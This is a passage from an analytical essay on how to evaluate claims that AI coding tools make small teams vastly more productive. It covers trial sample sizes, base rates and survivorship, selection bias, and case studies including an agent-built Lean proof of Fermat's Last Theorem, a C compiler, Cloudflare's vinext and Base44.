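None of these studies measures what a small team can produce over several months. A better test would randomise whole teams, because AI-written code from one member soon affects everyone else's work. Each team could get the same product to build, the same budget and six months. One group could use any AI tools and the other none. Before assigning the teams, the researchers would choose a measure of success, such as value added or scores from customers who don't know which teams used AI. They would also count every team in its original group, even if it gave up or secretly used AI.

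The number of teams needed in each group is approximately:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.842)² × s² / (ln R)²

R is the gain to detect (2 for a doubling), ln R is its natural logarithm, and s is the standard deviation of log output across teams. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5% if AI makes no difference, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of size R. With s equal to 1, as before, the numerator is about 15.7. For a doubling, (ln 2)² is 0.48, so each group needs 32.7 teams, rounded up to 33.

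| Gain to detect | Teams in each group | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2-fold | 473 | 946 |
| 1.5-fold | 96 | 192 |
| Twofold | 33 | 66 |
| Fivefold | 7 | 14 |
| Tenfold | 3 | 6 |

The last rows are too optimistic, because the formula relies on a normal approximation that is poor for tiny samples. With three teams in each group, the researchers could not estimate well how much teams normally vary. A standard t-test, which allows for this uncertainty, would have less than a 60% chance of detecting a tenfold gain. A test based only on the teams' ranking could not detect a gain of any size, because even if all three AI teams beat all three others, a result that lopsided in either direction would happen by chance 10% of the time. With five teams in each group, the t-test's chance of detecting a tenfold gain would exceed 80%.

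Teams that produce nothing also pose a problem, because many new products fail and zero has no logarithm. The researchers could instead score each product on a scale that allows for failure, but they would then need to recalculate the sample size.

Measuring each team's output before the trial would reduce the number of teams needed. If earlier output has a correlation of r with later output, the required number is multiplied by 1 − r². With a correlation of 0.9, the trial would need 90 teams in each group instead of 473 to detect a 1.2-fold gain. Becker and colleagues similarly used the programmers' own time forecasts to account for differences in task difficulty.

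Researchers have randomised whole startups, but finding people who will give up AI for six months would be harder. METR expects that assigning each developer to work entirely with or without AI would stop them from holding back particular tasks, but would make more of them refuse to join. Higher pay and a shorter trial would help with recruitment. The researchers could also let the comparison group use autocomplete but not agents, though the trial would then measure only what agents add.

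Researchers could therefore detect very large average gains cheaply, without waiting for national statistics. If each team costs $400,000 for six months, a trial of ten teams costs $4 million, which an AI company or a large investor could easily afford. A trial to detect a 1.2-fold gain without earlier records would cost about $380 million, so for gains of that size it makes more sense to study the records of firms that already use the tools.

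This works only if large gains are common among the teams in the trial. Suppose AI makes one team in 20 ten times as productive and has no effect on the rest. The typical (geometric mean) gain is then only about 12%, and the trial would need roughly 1,200 teams in each group to detect it. To test whether a few exceptional teams exist, the researchers should instead recruit teams that already claim very large gains, give them all a new project and randomly choose which ones keep their AI tools. If AI makes these teams exceptional, the ones that lose it should fall far behind the ones that keep it.

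## Allowing for luck and for the cases nobody hears about

A team's success can prove little about AI even when its output is real, its inputs are fully counted and the counterfactual is sensible, because people seldom hear about teams that used the same tools and failed. How much it proves depends on how many teams tried and how often similar teams succeeded before the tools existed.

### Tiny teams before AI coding tools

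Very small teams had enormous results long before 2022. Facebook (2012) agreed to buy Instagram, the 13-person company mentioned earlier, when it had no significant revenue, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook to snap up Instagram photo-sharing app for $1 billion*. Two years later, Facebook (2014) agreed to pay $16 billion for the messaging service WhatsApp, plus $3 billion in stock for its founders and employees. WBUR (2014) put their number at 55, so the $19 billion total came to about $345 million per person. That year, Microsoft (2014) also bought Mojang, the Swedish maker of Minecraft, for $2.5 billion. By most accounts, Mojang had about 40 staff.

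Some people have built very successful products alone. Markus Frind, the founder of Plenty of Fish, ran the site by himself from home until 2007, according to Vancouver Magazine's *Sex and Dating in Vancouver*. In an interview quoted in Memex's *Money for jam?*, he said he worked only about 10 hours a week. If so, the site's $10 million annual profit came to about $20,000 for each hour he worked. Eric Barone made the farming game Stardew Valley alone, according to *"Stardew Valley" has sold more than 20 million copies* from UW Tacoma, his old university. Sales have since passed 41 million.

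Only Frind and Barone worked in teams of ten or fewer, and a sale price doesn't measure output. But these cases show that some impressive ratios prove little. TurboAI, which turns lecture notes into flashcards, has 13 employees and 8.5 million users. Its founders said in *AI may be helping more people start their own businesses* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that without AI they would have needed more than 100 employees. They may be right, but their user count is not evidence of it, because TurboAI has about 650,000 users per employee and WhatsApp already had about 8 million monthly users per person in 2014.

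### How luck grows with the number of attempts

Since tiny teams could already do this, the tools would have to make such results more common or larger. More common per attempt, that is, because the number of successes also rises when more people try. If each attempt has a chance p of succeeding hugely, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose each attempt has a one in 100,000 chance of becoming a huge success. With 100,000 attempts, there is a 63% chance of at least one. If the number of attempts rises to 500,000 and teams get no better at their work, that chance rises to 99.3%, and the expected number of huge successes is five.

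The best result also gets more extreme as the number of teams grows. If the logarithm of output has a standard deviation of 1 across teams, as in the previous section's examples, one team in 1,000 produces more than 22 times as much as the typical team, and one in 100,000 produces more than 71 times as much. If the number of teams grew a hundredfold and nothing else changed, an observer who saw only the best team could conclude that top teams had become three times as productive.

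The same thing happens within one career. Marc Lou, quoted in *Solo founding is at an all-time high* (Carey, 2026), has founded 34 startups alone. A founder with a 5% chance of success each time would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in 34 tries, and a profile of the successful startup might not mention the others.

### Counting who tried

The number of attempts is hard to estimate because each source counts something different. The broadest US figure is applications to register a business. There were 5.6 million in 2025, up 24% since the launch of ChatGPT, according to PYMNTS's *Business Applications Jump 24% as AI Lowers Startup Costs* (2026). If one in 100,000 succeeded hugely, a single year's applicants would produce 56 huge successes.

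Most of these applications never lead to a company with staff. *US business applications fell faster than projected employer startups* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports 501,609 applications in October 2026. The Census Bureau expects 27,867 of those applicants, or 5.6%, to be paying employees within a year. The average since 2005 is 10.2%, according to Finder. The lower share could mean applicants have become less serious or more of them intend to work alone. The figures can't separate the two, because a founder who earns $5 million without hiring anyone is counted the same way as one who never started.

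Total business applications also haven't kept rising since coding agents improved in late 2025. The Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics* (2026) lists 535,041 in November 2025 and 534,947 in September 2026.

Estimates of how many startups have a single founder range from a quarter to nearly two-thirds:

| Source | Period | Share with one founder |
|---|---|---|
| Stripe Atlas, which sets up companies | Second quarter of 2026 | 63% |
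| Carta, which keeps startups' ownership records | 2025 | 36% |
| altshare, which manages startup equity | Second quarter of 2026 | Nearly 25% |

The first figure, from Carey, covers only C corporations, the usual legal form for US startups that want investors. The second comes from Carta's *Founder Ownership Report 2026* (2026), and the third from CTech. According to the newsletter Solo Founders, Stripe counts companies when they incorporate and Carta once they start raising money, by which time many solo founders may have given up or found a partner. Anyone comparing a successful solo founder with "startups in general" should therefore specify which startups the comparison includes.

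The trend also predates the tools. Carta's figure has doubled in ten years, and *Solo Founders Report 2025* (Walker and Shad, 2025) puts it at 23.7% in 2019, three years before GitHub Copilot came out.

Small staffs have also become normal. *State of Startup Compensation H2 2025* (Neville, Dowd and Steinfeld, 2026) reports that the median startup on Carta has four employees when it raises its seed round, usually its first large investment. A four-person company is therefore typical at that stage, whatever tools it uses.

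### What one famous case is worth

The likelihood ratio measures how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is the chance of seeing the evidence if a claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. Multiplying the odds of the claim before seeing the evidence by this ratio gives the odds after seeing it.

Someone might give even odds to the claim that AI coding tools have raised the rate of huge successes tenfold, from one attempt in 100,000 to one in 10,000. The table shows how much they should change those odds on learning that at least one team has succeeded hugely.

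| Attempts | Chance of a success if the claim is false | Chance if it is true | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 9.6 | 91% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 63% | 6.6 | 87% |
| 100,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | 1.6 | 61% |
| 500,000 | 99.3% | over 99.9% | 1.01 | 50.2% |

A small team's success is strong evidence of a productivity shift if 1,000 teams tried, but almost no evidence if 500,000 did. Americans alone file millions of business applications a year, so one famous case should barely change anyone's mind.

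A case that survives scrutiny is stronger evidence. In the earlier example about missing cases, a convincing public case had a likelihood ratio of 8, but that figure applies only if someone has counted the team's inputs and estimated its counterfactual. Few famous cases have been checked this way.

Counting successes is better still, provided we know how many to expect. If past experience suggests five huge successes in a year and ten occur, the chance of getting ten or more by luck is about 3%. This does not make it 97% likely that the tools worked, because to get that probability we need an alternative to compare with. Ten successes are 6.9 times as likely if the true rate has doubled as if it has stayed the same, so if we had thought those two possibilities equally likely, the probability of doubling would rise to 87%. The count also limits how large the gain can be. If the tools had made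 success ten times as common, we would expect about fifty successes, and seeing only ten would be almost impossible.

If the expected number, five, is only the previous year's total, it is partly luck too. With the same number of attempts in both years and no change in the true success rate, at least ten of the fifteen successes would fall in the second year about 15% of the time. The 3% figure applies only if the expected number is based on many years of data.

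The definition of success must also stay fixed. If investors start paying twice as much for the same profits, more companies will reach a billion-dollar valuation without producing anything extra. Such a boom affects many companies at once, so their successes are not independent and large counts become more likely than the formula implies. Someone who checks twenty kinds of software also has about a 48% chance of finding, by luck, at least one with ten or more successes where five were expected.

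### More attempts or better results

People who believe in large gains can reply that AI caused the extra attempts, and there is good evidence for this from China. In *AI as "Co-founder"*, Cai, Gu and colleagues (2025) divided the country into cells of about five square kilometres and used records of more than 12 million new firms. They compared cells where someone had filed an AI patent in the 2010s with other cells in the same city, before and after the release of ChatGPT. The cells with AI patents each gained about five extra new firms a quarter, or 51,000 across the country, about 6% of all new firms. Cells with other kinds of patents had no comparable rise.

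All the extra firms were small, and more of the founders were starting their first company. The data end in 2024, so the study covers chatbots and early tools, not today's coding agents. It also misses any effect AI had equally in both kinds of cell.

The US evidence is weaker. Axios' *Nasdaq sees AI behind solo founder boom* (2026) reports that applications from one-person businesses have risen by more than 20% since early 2025, with nearly half the growth in industries that use AI heavily. But tax changes also pushed people who sell on sites like Etsy and eBay to register as businesses.

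Whether more attempts mean higher productivity depends on how much work each one takes. If a founder can test an idea in three months instead of a year, with the same chance of success, they can expect four times as many successes per year of work, which is a productivity gain. If instead four times as many founders each spend a year on an idea, successes also quadruple, but productivity has not changed. The news would look the same in both cases, so successes per founder-year is a better measure of productivity.

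If only the number of founders is growing, customers get more products to choose from and more founders fail, but a given team has no reason to expect better results from adopting the tools. If each founder is producing more per year, other teams have good reason to copy the method, and the gain could eventually show up in national productivity.

On Product Hunt, a website where people launch new software, much of the growth has been in brief experiments. Kim, Kang and Song (2026), in *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top*, studied 160,143 launches up to July 2025. There were 29,326 launches in 2022, and the yearly rate had about doubled by 2025, mostly because of people working alone. The share of solo launches with no update on the site within a year rose from 95.1% to 97%. That share overstates how many people gave up, because a product can improve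 without its maker posting about it there. The number of solo launches with an update may also have grown, by about a fifth if solo launches doubled.

Teams' share of the site's daily top ten rose from 50% to 53%. This suggests that solo makers did not catch up with teams, but it can't show whether the best products improved, because the list has ten places a day however good the products are.

Revenue is better evidence. According to Stripe, the median solo-founded startup on Stripe Atlas had 23% less revenue in its first six months in 2025 than the year before, while revenue at the top decile was 19% higher. An influx of weak newcomers would explain the fall in the median but not the rise at the top, because adding weak companies to a group lowers its top decile too. Something else must have raised revenue there, perhaps AI tools or strong demand for AI products.

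However, Carey reports in *Stripe Atlas startups in 2025* that the median for all 23,000 companies Atlas set up that year rose by 39%. Both results can be true only if startups with several founders did far better than solo ones, or if the two analyses covered different companies. The number of startups that reached $100,000 of revenue in six months rose by 56%. Patrick Collison, Stripe's chief executive, writes in *Atlas Year* that the proportion reaching it rose too, so the increase can't be explained only by more startups being founded. He is "not exactly sure how to explain this".

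One explanation is a change in Stripe's rules. From January 2025, new companies could take payments immediately instead of waiting for a tax number, which could take founders outside the US up to five months. Carey credits this with part of the faster start but treats the growth in revenue as separate. The two are partly linked, because a company that can charge customers for all of its first six months will usually earn more than one that can charge only in the last month. About 44% of Atlas startups are based outside the US, so the effect could be large.

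### Who takes up the tools

Even a comparison that includes the failures can mislead if more capable people are more likely to use AI. Maor Shlomo built Base44, a tool for making apps by describing them, in four months. *Solo founders are using AI to do the work of entire teams* (Nolan, 2026) describes how he had already spent seven years building a data company of more than 100 people. Comparing him with a typical solo founder would credit AI with the benefit of that experience.

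Harding (2026), in *AI Coding Tools Attract Top Performers*, tried to measure this effect among employed programmers. Harding runs GitClear, which sells software for measuring developers' work. The study covers 2,172 developer-weeks at commercial firms between September and December 2025. A developer-week is one person's work for one week, so the data could come from as few as about 125 people. LeadDev's *AI doesn't create great developers, it amplifies them* (2026) describes the sample as more than 2,000 developers, which may greatly overstate its size.

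Regular AI users produced 4.2 times as much as non-users, on a score that combines commits with GitClear's own measure of lasting changes to code. But when Harding compared the regular users with themselves in the same weeks of 2024, their output had risen by only 25%. If the non-users' output stayed about level, as LeadDev's figures suggest, the regular users were already producing more than three times as much a year earlier, so most of the gap came from differences between the people rather than from the latest tools.

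Harding points out that senior engineers and startups took up AI early, which could help explain the gap. The median developer at a startup produces 89% more lasting code than the median developer at a large company. Comparing a startup that uses AI with a large company that doesn't would therefore show a big difference even if AI had no effect.

The 25% could also be too high or too low as an estimate of AI's effect. Harding sorted developers by how much AI they used in a given week, and people may use it more when they are busy, which would exaggerate the gain. Some had probably already been using AI in 2024, which would hide part of the gain. Regular users also rewrote or deleted 87 lines of new code a week soon after writing them, compared with 9 for non-users.

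The heaviest users matter most for claims about outsized results. According to LeadDev, they produced 81% more lasting code than a year earlier, but Harding warns that the group was too small for statistical significance. It remains possible that a few people gain much more than 25%.

GitClear has a commercial interest in persuading managers that AI's effects need careful measurement, and the study offers readers the same analysis of their own teams. That gives it no obvious reason to prefer a 25% gain over a fourfold one, but other researchers can't easily check the result, because GitClear designed the score and calculated it from data in its own systems. Selection can also make a gain look smaller, as it did in METR's second trial, where developers held back some tasks.

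### Choosing the teams before they succeed

The best protection against all this is to choose the teams before anyone knows how they will do. Startup accelerators, which admit young companies in batches, make this fairly easy. A researcher can list every company in a batch on the day it starts and record its size, its founders' experience and the tools it uses. They then choose a measure, a threshold and a date, such as $500,000 of value added in the second year. Companies that close stay in the sample and count as failures.

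Recording team size at the start matters because a company's results change it. Companies that do well often hire, and those that run out of money shrink. Sorting companies by their final size would therefore move many of the successes out of the small group and many of the failures into it.

The threshold has to be low enough for a batch to contain more than a few successes, because a small number can double by luck. Suppose a batch has 150 companies and 2% of earlier companies reached the threshold, so three successes are expected. Luck alone would produce six or more about 8% of the time. With a threshold that 10% of earlier companies reached, 15 successes are expected, and luck alone would produce 30 or more less than 0.1% of the time. If no company in the batch reaches the threshold, the true rate could still be as high as about 2%, so a single batch can't test claims about one company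 in 100,000.

Earlier batches are a fair comparison only if the accelerator chose companies in much the same way. If applications double but the number of places doesn't, the accelerator can pick stronger founders, and the new batch may do better without any help from AI. Researchers can partly correct for this by comparing founders with similar records, as some studies of whole startup cohorts do.

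Someone who hears about a remarkable team can do a rough version of this in an afternoon. The team probably belonged to some group before it became famous, such as an accelerator batch or an investor's portfolio, and the names of the other members are often public. If it was the best of 150 companies, the natural comparison is with the best company in each batch from before 2022. It also helps to ask whoever recommended the team to name ten more that have not succeeded yet, and to check on all ten a year later.

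## Judging individual projects

A famous project can show what AI coding tools make possible if someone has checked the work, but it can't show how often similar teams succeed. The first of the five projects in this section is a mathematical proof, which a computer can check completely. The last is a startup that only its customers and its buyer could judge. For each project, it helps to ask what the team made, what went into it, how long people would have taken without AI, who publicised the result and whether it lasted.

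### Proofs that a computer can check

In 1995, Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started a project in 2024 to formalise a proof of the theorem, which means rewriting it with no steps left out so that a program called a proof assistant, in this case Lean, can check each one. He holds a five-year grant for the project, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. In August 2026, agents running an unreleased Anthropic model finished the formalisation in 11 days.

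Anthropic credits dozens of agents with writing the 13 million lines of Lean, and says one researcher, Tianyi Peng, guided them by occasionally telling them what to prioritise. But other people had done a lot of work before the run began. The agents' first attempts failed because they lost track of the project. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a shared map of which theorems depend on which. DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, names Peng and three others as the platform's builders. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the agents also adapted 106 files from two existing projects, one of them Buzzard's, and relied on Mathlib, the main community library of Lean proofs.

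Anthropic doesn't give the cost, but says the run produced about six billion output tokens (the fragments of text that a model writes). In the compiler project described below, 140 million output tokens and the input that went with them cost just under $20,000. At the same rate, the Fermat run would have cost about $850,000, although the unreleased model may have cost more or less to run. That would pay for more than five years of a researcher's work at $150,000 a year, so the project probably saved far more time than money.

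Five years is about 166 times as long as 11 days, but this ratio of calendar times is a poor measure of relative labour, because dozens of agents worked in parallel around the clock. The two projects' results may also differ in quality. Much of a formalisation's value comes from definitions and smaller theorems that other people can reuse, and Anthropic says its code is not yet in a form that Mathlib would accept. Buzzard is more positive and says AI formalisations are now robust enough to build on.

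Lean's approval is strong evidence that the proof is correct, but Lean can have bugs. Five days after Anthropic's announcement, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a bug that made Lean accept a bogus proof of the theorem short enough to fit in a screenshot. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. Anthropic had run its proof through two outside checkers, which makes it very unlikely that the result depends on a bug in Lean. One of them also confirmed that the theorem matches Mathlib's statement of it, which matters because a proof assistant can't check whether a theorem says what its author meant.

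The result is strong evidence that a small team can now do something no team of its size could do before, because the goal was fixed in advance and Anthropic could not lower the standard. The number of failed attempts hardly matters, since a false proof cannot pass by luck. A reliable checker also removes the review bottleneck. Lean checked the whole Fermat proof, so nobody has to read its lines, which number about 10.5 million without automatically generated boilerplate. At 500 lines an hour, reading them would take a person 21,000 hours, or more than ten working years.

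However, the proof is weak evidence of commercial value. Mathematicians already accepted the theorem, so the main benefits are greater confidence and better tools for checking other proofs. The project did not depend on customer demand, and its goal never changed. Anthropic also had an interest in publicising the work, since it sells its models.

In a smaller experiment, closer to what an ordinary small team could afford, Anthropic's researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions to formalise Vinogradov's three primes theorem in three days. The theorem says that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

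### A compiler built by 16 agents

Most software has no equivalent of Lean, but some has a test suite, a collection of automatic tests that a program should pass. Projects that rebuild existing software can often reuse the original's tests. Tests are a weaker check than a proof assistant because they cover only the cases somebody thought of.

A compiler translates programmers' code into instructions for a processor. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes having 16 Claude Opus 4.6 agents write a compiler for the C language in February 2026. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents wrote 100,000 lines of code without internet access. The compiler can build the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor and passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

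The bill of just under $20,000 equals about 17 working days of an engineer who costs $300,000 a year. It is hard to believe that any engineer could write such a compiler in that time. That comparison leaves out Carlini's own hours, which he doesn't report. He spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' working environment. When the agents began breaking old features each time they added a new one, he built a system to stop them. When all 16 got stuck on the same bug while compiling Linux, he split up the work by compiling most of Linux with GCC, an established free compiler, and the remaining files with the new one, so that each agent could look for faults in different files.

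Carlini is unusually open about the defects. Programs built with the compiler run more slowly than those built with GCC, even when all of GCC's optimisations are turned off. The compiler also relies on GCC for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs. Its assembler and linker, which handle the last stages of building a program, were still unreliable. He tried hard to fix several of these problems but often broke something else.

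Chris Lattner, an outside expert who created the compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code and was still impressed. Willison quotes his view that rewriting and translating existing software is becoming a job for AI. Carlini works for Anthropic, which gains from the story, but he also reports how earlier models fell short when he gave them the same task. The first Claude 4 models barely managed a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project.

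GCC is free and better, so the new compiler has almost no commercial value. Carlini meant it as a test of what the models could do, so the result would stand even if he abandoned the code.

### Cloudflare's rebuild of Next.js

Next.js is a popular framework for building websites, developed mainly by the hosting company Vercel. Cloudflare, a competitor of Vercel, wanted Next.js sites to run more easily on its own servers. Faulkner, an engineering manager, says in *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week* that he rebuilt the framework in under a week in February 2026 by directing Claude, for about $1,100 in model usage. The result, vinext, covered 94% of the functions Next.js offers programmers. Faulkner thinks a team would normally have needed months or years, and Cloudflare had tried once before and failed.

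Suppose a team of four would have needed six months, or about 500 person-days. Faulkner's week and the model usage cost about as much as six days of an engineer's time, so the gain on the first version would be more than eightyfold. But Faulkner acknowledged that the first version was experimental. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Releases Experimental Next.js Alternative Built with AI Assistance* (2026) reports critics' objections that no human had read the code and that it depended on tests and a build tool, Vite, written by people.

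Serious defects turned up within days. Hacktron's *vinext* (2026) describes an automatic security scan that reported 45 problems. Its author confirmed 24 of them by hand, and four were critical. In the worst case, two people using a website at the same moment could get each other's login credentials. Vinext had passed its tests because they sent only one request at a time.

Another of these bugs shows what a specification can leave out. Next.js stores copies of some responses to save time, but it doesn't share them between users when a request contains login details. According to Hacktron, this rule came from problems on live websites and appears in neither the documentation nor the tests. The agents that built Vinext reproduced what was written down but missed this rule, so the first user's private profile could go to everyone who asked for theirs afterwards.

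Hacktron sells security scanning, so it had a reason to emphasize these flaws. Vercel's chief executive, who announced seven confirmed vulnerabilities, had an even clearer motive. But Cloudflare fixed the problems, which suggests they were real. Hacktron also says that first versions written by humans are just as fragile, so the defects don't show that AI did worse than a human team would have done in its first week.

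Vinext has lasted long enough to reach its first beta, a version for wider testing. *Cloudflare’s vinext project reaches beta 1* reports that the beta came about 20 weeks after the announcement. The beta still could not prepare unchanging pages in advance, which Next.js can do. Cloudflare now recommends vinext as the default way to run Next.js sites on its platform, while still calling it a beta.

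"Rebuilt in a week" clearly describes only the first stage, and including those 20 weeks makes a big difference to the estimated gain. If two people spent them working full time on vinext, they added 200 working days to the original six. If the human team's 500 days would have produced something as good as the beta, the gain falls from more than eightyfold to about 2.4-fold. Cloudflare has not said how much labour the beta took, so the true figure could be well above or below this.

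### ChatGPT's advertising business

The ChatGPT ads product is harder to judge because it was new and had no existing test suite to pass. InfoQ's *Lessons from Building a $100M Product in Six Weeks at OpenAI* (2026) reports a November talk by Brian Yang, an engineer at the company, who said that Codex agents had built the product with no human-written code. In his abstract for QCon San Francisco (2026), where he spoke, Yang gives under six weeks as the time the product took to reach $100 million of annual recurring revenue, not the time it took to build. He writes that he used Codex from the first day, but does not give the build time, team size or cost.

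Later coverage also inflated the revenue figure. In March, an OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the ads had passed $100 million in annualised revenue, according to PPC Land. In May, Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) described this as more than $100 million "banked" in six weeks. At a rate of $100 million a year, six weeks would bring in about $11.5 million, and the pilot probably earned less because it had to grow to that rate.

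Most of this revenue depended on an audience that the ads team did not create. About 85% of ChatGPT's users were eligible to see ads, but fewer than 20% saw one on any given day, so OpenAI could raise its revenue a lot by showing ads more often, with hardly any new code. The coding agents contributed by getting the product out sooner. If they brought the launch forward by three months, that would be worth about $25 million of revenue at the March rate. Other companies would gain much less from the same three months because few have an audience that large.

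Yang says nobody wrote the product's code by hand, but people still decided what to build, designed the system, reviewed batches of changes and chose what to release. The problems he named included careless code and unsafe actions by agents. OpenAI has estimated that another product, with a million lines of code written entirely by Codex, took about a tenth of the time it would have taken to write by hand. This is weak evidence of a tenfold gain because it is the builders' own guess and OpenAI sells Codex.

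The business has held up well so far. eMarketer's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads hit $100 million in annualized revenues, but doubts remain* described an experimental pilot in March, with advertisers still unhappy about parts of it. Axios (2026) reported that by the end of August, annualised revenue had reached $1 billion and tens of thousands of advertisers were using the product in more than 40 countries. A product with serious faults would have struggled to grow that fast. But the growth came partly from opening in new countries and letting advertisers buy ads without going through OpenAI's staff, so we can't use it to measure how productive the engineers were.

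### Base44 and its sale to Wix

Base44 is the only one of the five that began as an independent small company. Maor Shlomo, whose earlier data company is mentioned in the previous section, started it alone in late 2024, and the website company Wix bought it in June 2025 for $80 million in cash. AI Native Playbook's *The Solocorn* (2026) reports that he wrote none of the user interface code by hand and released new versions 13 times a day in the early weeks. The company had eight employees by the time of the sale, though headlines described it as having a single owner. About $25 million of the price was for retaining staff, so Wix paid roughly $55 million for the business itself.

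Wix paid $80 million for Base44 mostly because of what it hoped to earn later. Base44 made a profit of $189,000 in May 2025, or about $2.3 million a year at that rate, so the price was about 35 times that annual figure.

Reported profit and revenue put rough limits on Base44's value added, which must be at least as large as profit and can't be larger than revenue. Annualised profit was about $284,000 per employee. Annual recurring revenue was reportedly $3.5 million, or about $438,000 per employee, although neither Wix nor Shlomo has confirmed it. If both figures are right and May was a typical month, value added was between about $284,000 and $438,000 per employee. Public software companies have about $400,000 of revenue per employee, before subtracting their purchases. By this measure, Base44 was doing about as well per person as a good established company, which is impressive after six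 months but not outsized.

Shlomo also used AI to write the software, and the software itself used language models to build apps for customers. A team that had written every line by hand would still have benefited from the product's use of language models and from the demand for such products in 2025. Shlomo's experience helped too, and he used tools from before coding agents became reliable. The case is good evidence that an able founder could build a saleable company very quickly with early tools, but it doesn't show how much slower he would have been without them.

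Base44's record after its sale to Wix in June 2025 is less useful for judging a small team. Wix has since been able to supply staff, money and customers, so any growth after the sale is partly Wix's doing. Wix also has reason to present the purchase as a success.

### Testing whether the work lasts

Software needs maintenance after launch, and this can shrink a large productivity gain. Suppose people would need 26 weeks to build a product, AI cuts this to one week, and either version then needs ten weeks of maintenance a year. After two years, the human version has taken 46 weeks of work and the AI version 21, so the gain is 2.2-fold instead of 26-fold. If the AI version is harder to maintain and needs 15 weeks a year, the gain is only 1.5-fold. This is a real risk when nobody on the team has read the code. If agents can also do most of the maintenance and cut it to two weeks a year, the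 gain is more than ninefold.

Reported defects are useful evidence, but their number depends on how many people are looking. Vinext was famous, widely available and embarrassing to a competitor, so experts examined it immediately. An obscure app might have just as many defects and no reports. How quickly a team fixes serious problems, and whether its fixes cause new ones, are usually more informative than the number of problems.

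Abandonment is easier to check. For an open-source project, the dates of recent releases and the replies to bug reports are public. A private company can say whether customers from its first few months still use the product and how many people now maintain it. Six months is a reasonable minimum to wait before checking. A project that has grown from one maintainer to ten in that time may be doing very well, but the original headcount no longer reflects the labor it requires. This check doesn't apply to experiments such as Carlini's compiler, which only had to work once.

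### Which projects gain most

The clearest predictor of a large gain is an exact description of the finished product. Faulkner credits the speed of vinext's development to Next.js's thorough documentation, its thousands of tests, the build tool Vite and a model good enough to handle a project of that size. He says the project would have gone much less well if any one of these had been missing. The Fermat proof and the compiler also had exact targets. In all three cases, other people had already worked out what to make, which is often the slowest part of developing a new product.

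Suppose deciding what a product should do and writing tests for it takes 40% of the work, and AI makes the other 60% ten times as fast. By Amdahl's law, a team starting from scratch finishes about 2.2 times as fast. A team that copies a product with public tests skips the first 40% whether or not it uses AI, so AI makes its whole project ten times as fast. Rebuilds look so impressive partly because they leave out the work that AI speeds up least.

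It also helps if the work splits into pieces that agents can do at the same time. The Fermat proof was split into about 29,500 theorems, and Prove2Me's map showed the agents which ones to try next. Carlini's 16 agents worked well while they had hundreds of separate tests to fix, but were no better than one when they all faced the same bug in Linux.

Somebody also has to recognise a wrong answer that looks right. LogRocket lists this as one condition for a large gain, and Faulkner says he had to correct the AI regularly. A beginner with the same tools and budget might not have noticed when the AI was heading for a dead end. Gains are also larger where mistakes do little harm, as in a first prototype.

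Revenue is harder to predict from any of this. ChatGPT's ads earned a great deal because OpenAI already had an enormous audience, while the compiler earned nothing, even though it was harder to engineer for its size and budget. When a small team does something remarkable, it therefore helps to ask whether it started with a specification, a checker and customers.

### Verdicts on the five projects

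| Project | What went into it | Human comparison | Later record | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 11 days, dozens of agents, one researcher's guidance, a platform built by four people | Five-year grant | Passed outside checkers; not yet fit for Mathlib | Strong evidence of a new capability; little about commercial value |
| C compiler | Two weeks, 16 agents, just under $20,000, one researcher's unrecorded hours | No timetable, but far more than 17 days of an engineer's work | Known defects; never meant as a product | Strong evidence that agents can build complex software to a specification |
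| vinext | Under a week, one manager, about $1,100 | Months or years, by the builder's estimate | Critical flaws, since fixed; beta after 20 weeks | Very large gain on a first version; much smaller gain likely on a dependable product |
| ChatGPT ads | Codex agents, a team of unstated size, ChatGPT's audience | None given | $1 billion annualised revenue by August 2026 | Agents can build a major commercial product; no measure of productivity |
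| Base44 | About six months, one founder at first, eight employees at the sale | None; the founder was very experienced | Now part of Wix | Impressive young company; AI's share of the credit unknown |

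## Comparing groups of firms

Suppose 900 of 1,000 startups use AI coding tools, and 5% of startups succeed whether or not they use them. A magazine that profiled all 50 successes would find that 45 used AI, which looks impressive even though the tools made no difference. Someone who had listed all 1,000 startups at the start would see the same 5% success rate among users and non-users. Several studies now start from such a list, and the strongest also assigned firms to groups at random.

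### A trial with 515 startups

*Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 515 high-growth startups. All of them joined an online programme that began in September 2025, and received technical training, access to leading AI models and credits to use them. About half also attended workshops on how other firms had reorganised their work around AI, while the rest attended workshops on general business skills. The trial measured the value of knowing where to use AI, not the value of AI itself, because both groups had access to it.

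The startups that learned about other firms found 44% more uses for AI, mostly in product development and strategy, and completed 12% more tasks. They were 18% more likely to acquire paying customers and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes one of these startups, which had no technical staff and used AI to classify documents, check compliance and price bids. It went from no revenue to $40,000 from four customers during the programme.

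It is odd that these startups completed only 12% more tasks but earned 90% more revenue, because among the developers on GitHub the gains shrank as the work got closer to customers. Part of the difference is that more of these startups had any revenue. If 18% more of them had paying customers, those that did must have earned about 1.6 times as much on average as those in the comparison group. They may have chosen more valuable tasks, as the workshops were meant to teach them to do. The workshops also encouraged founders to build AI into their products, so some of the extra revenue may have come from strong demand for AI products rather than from faster work.

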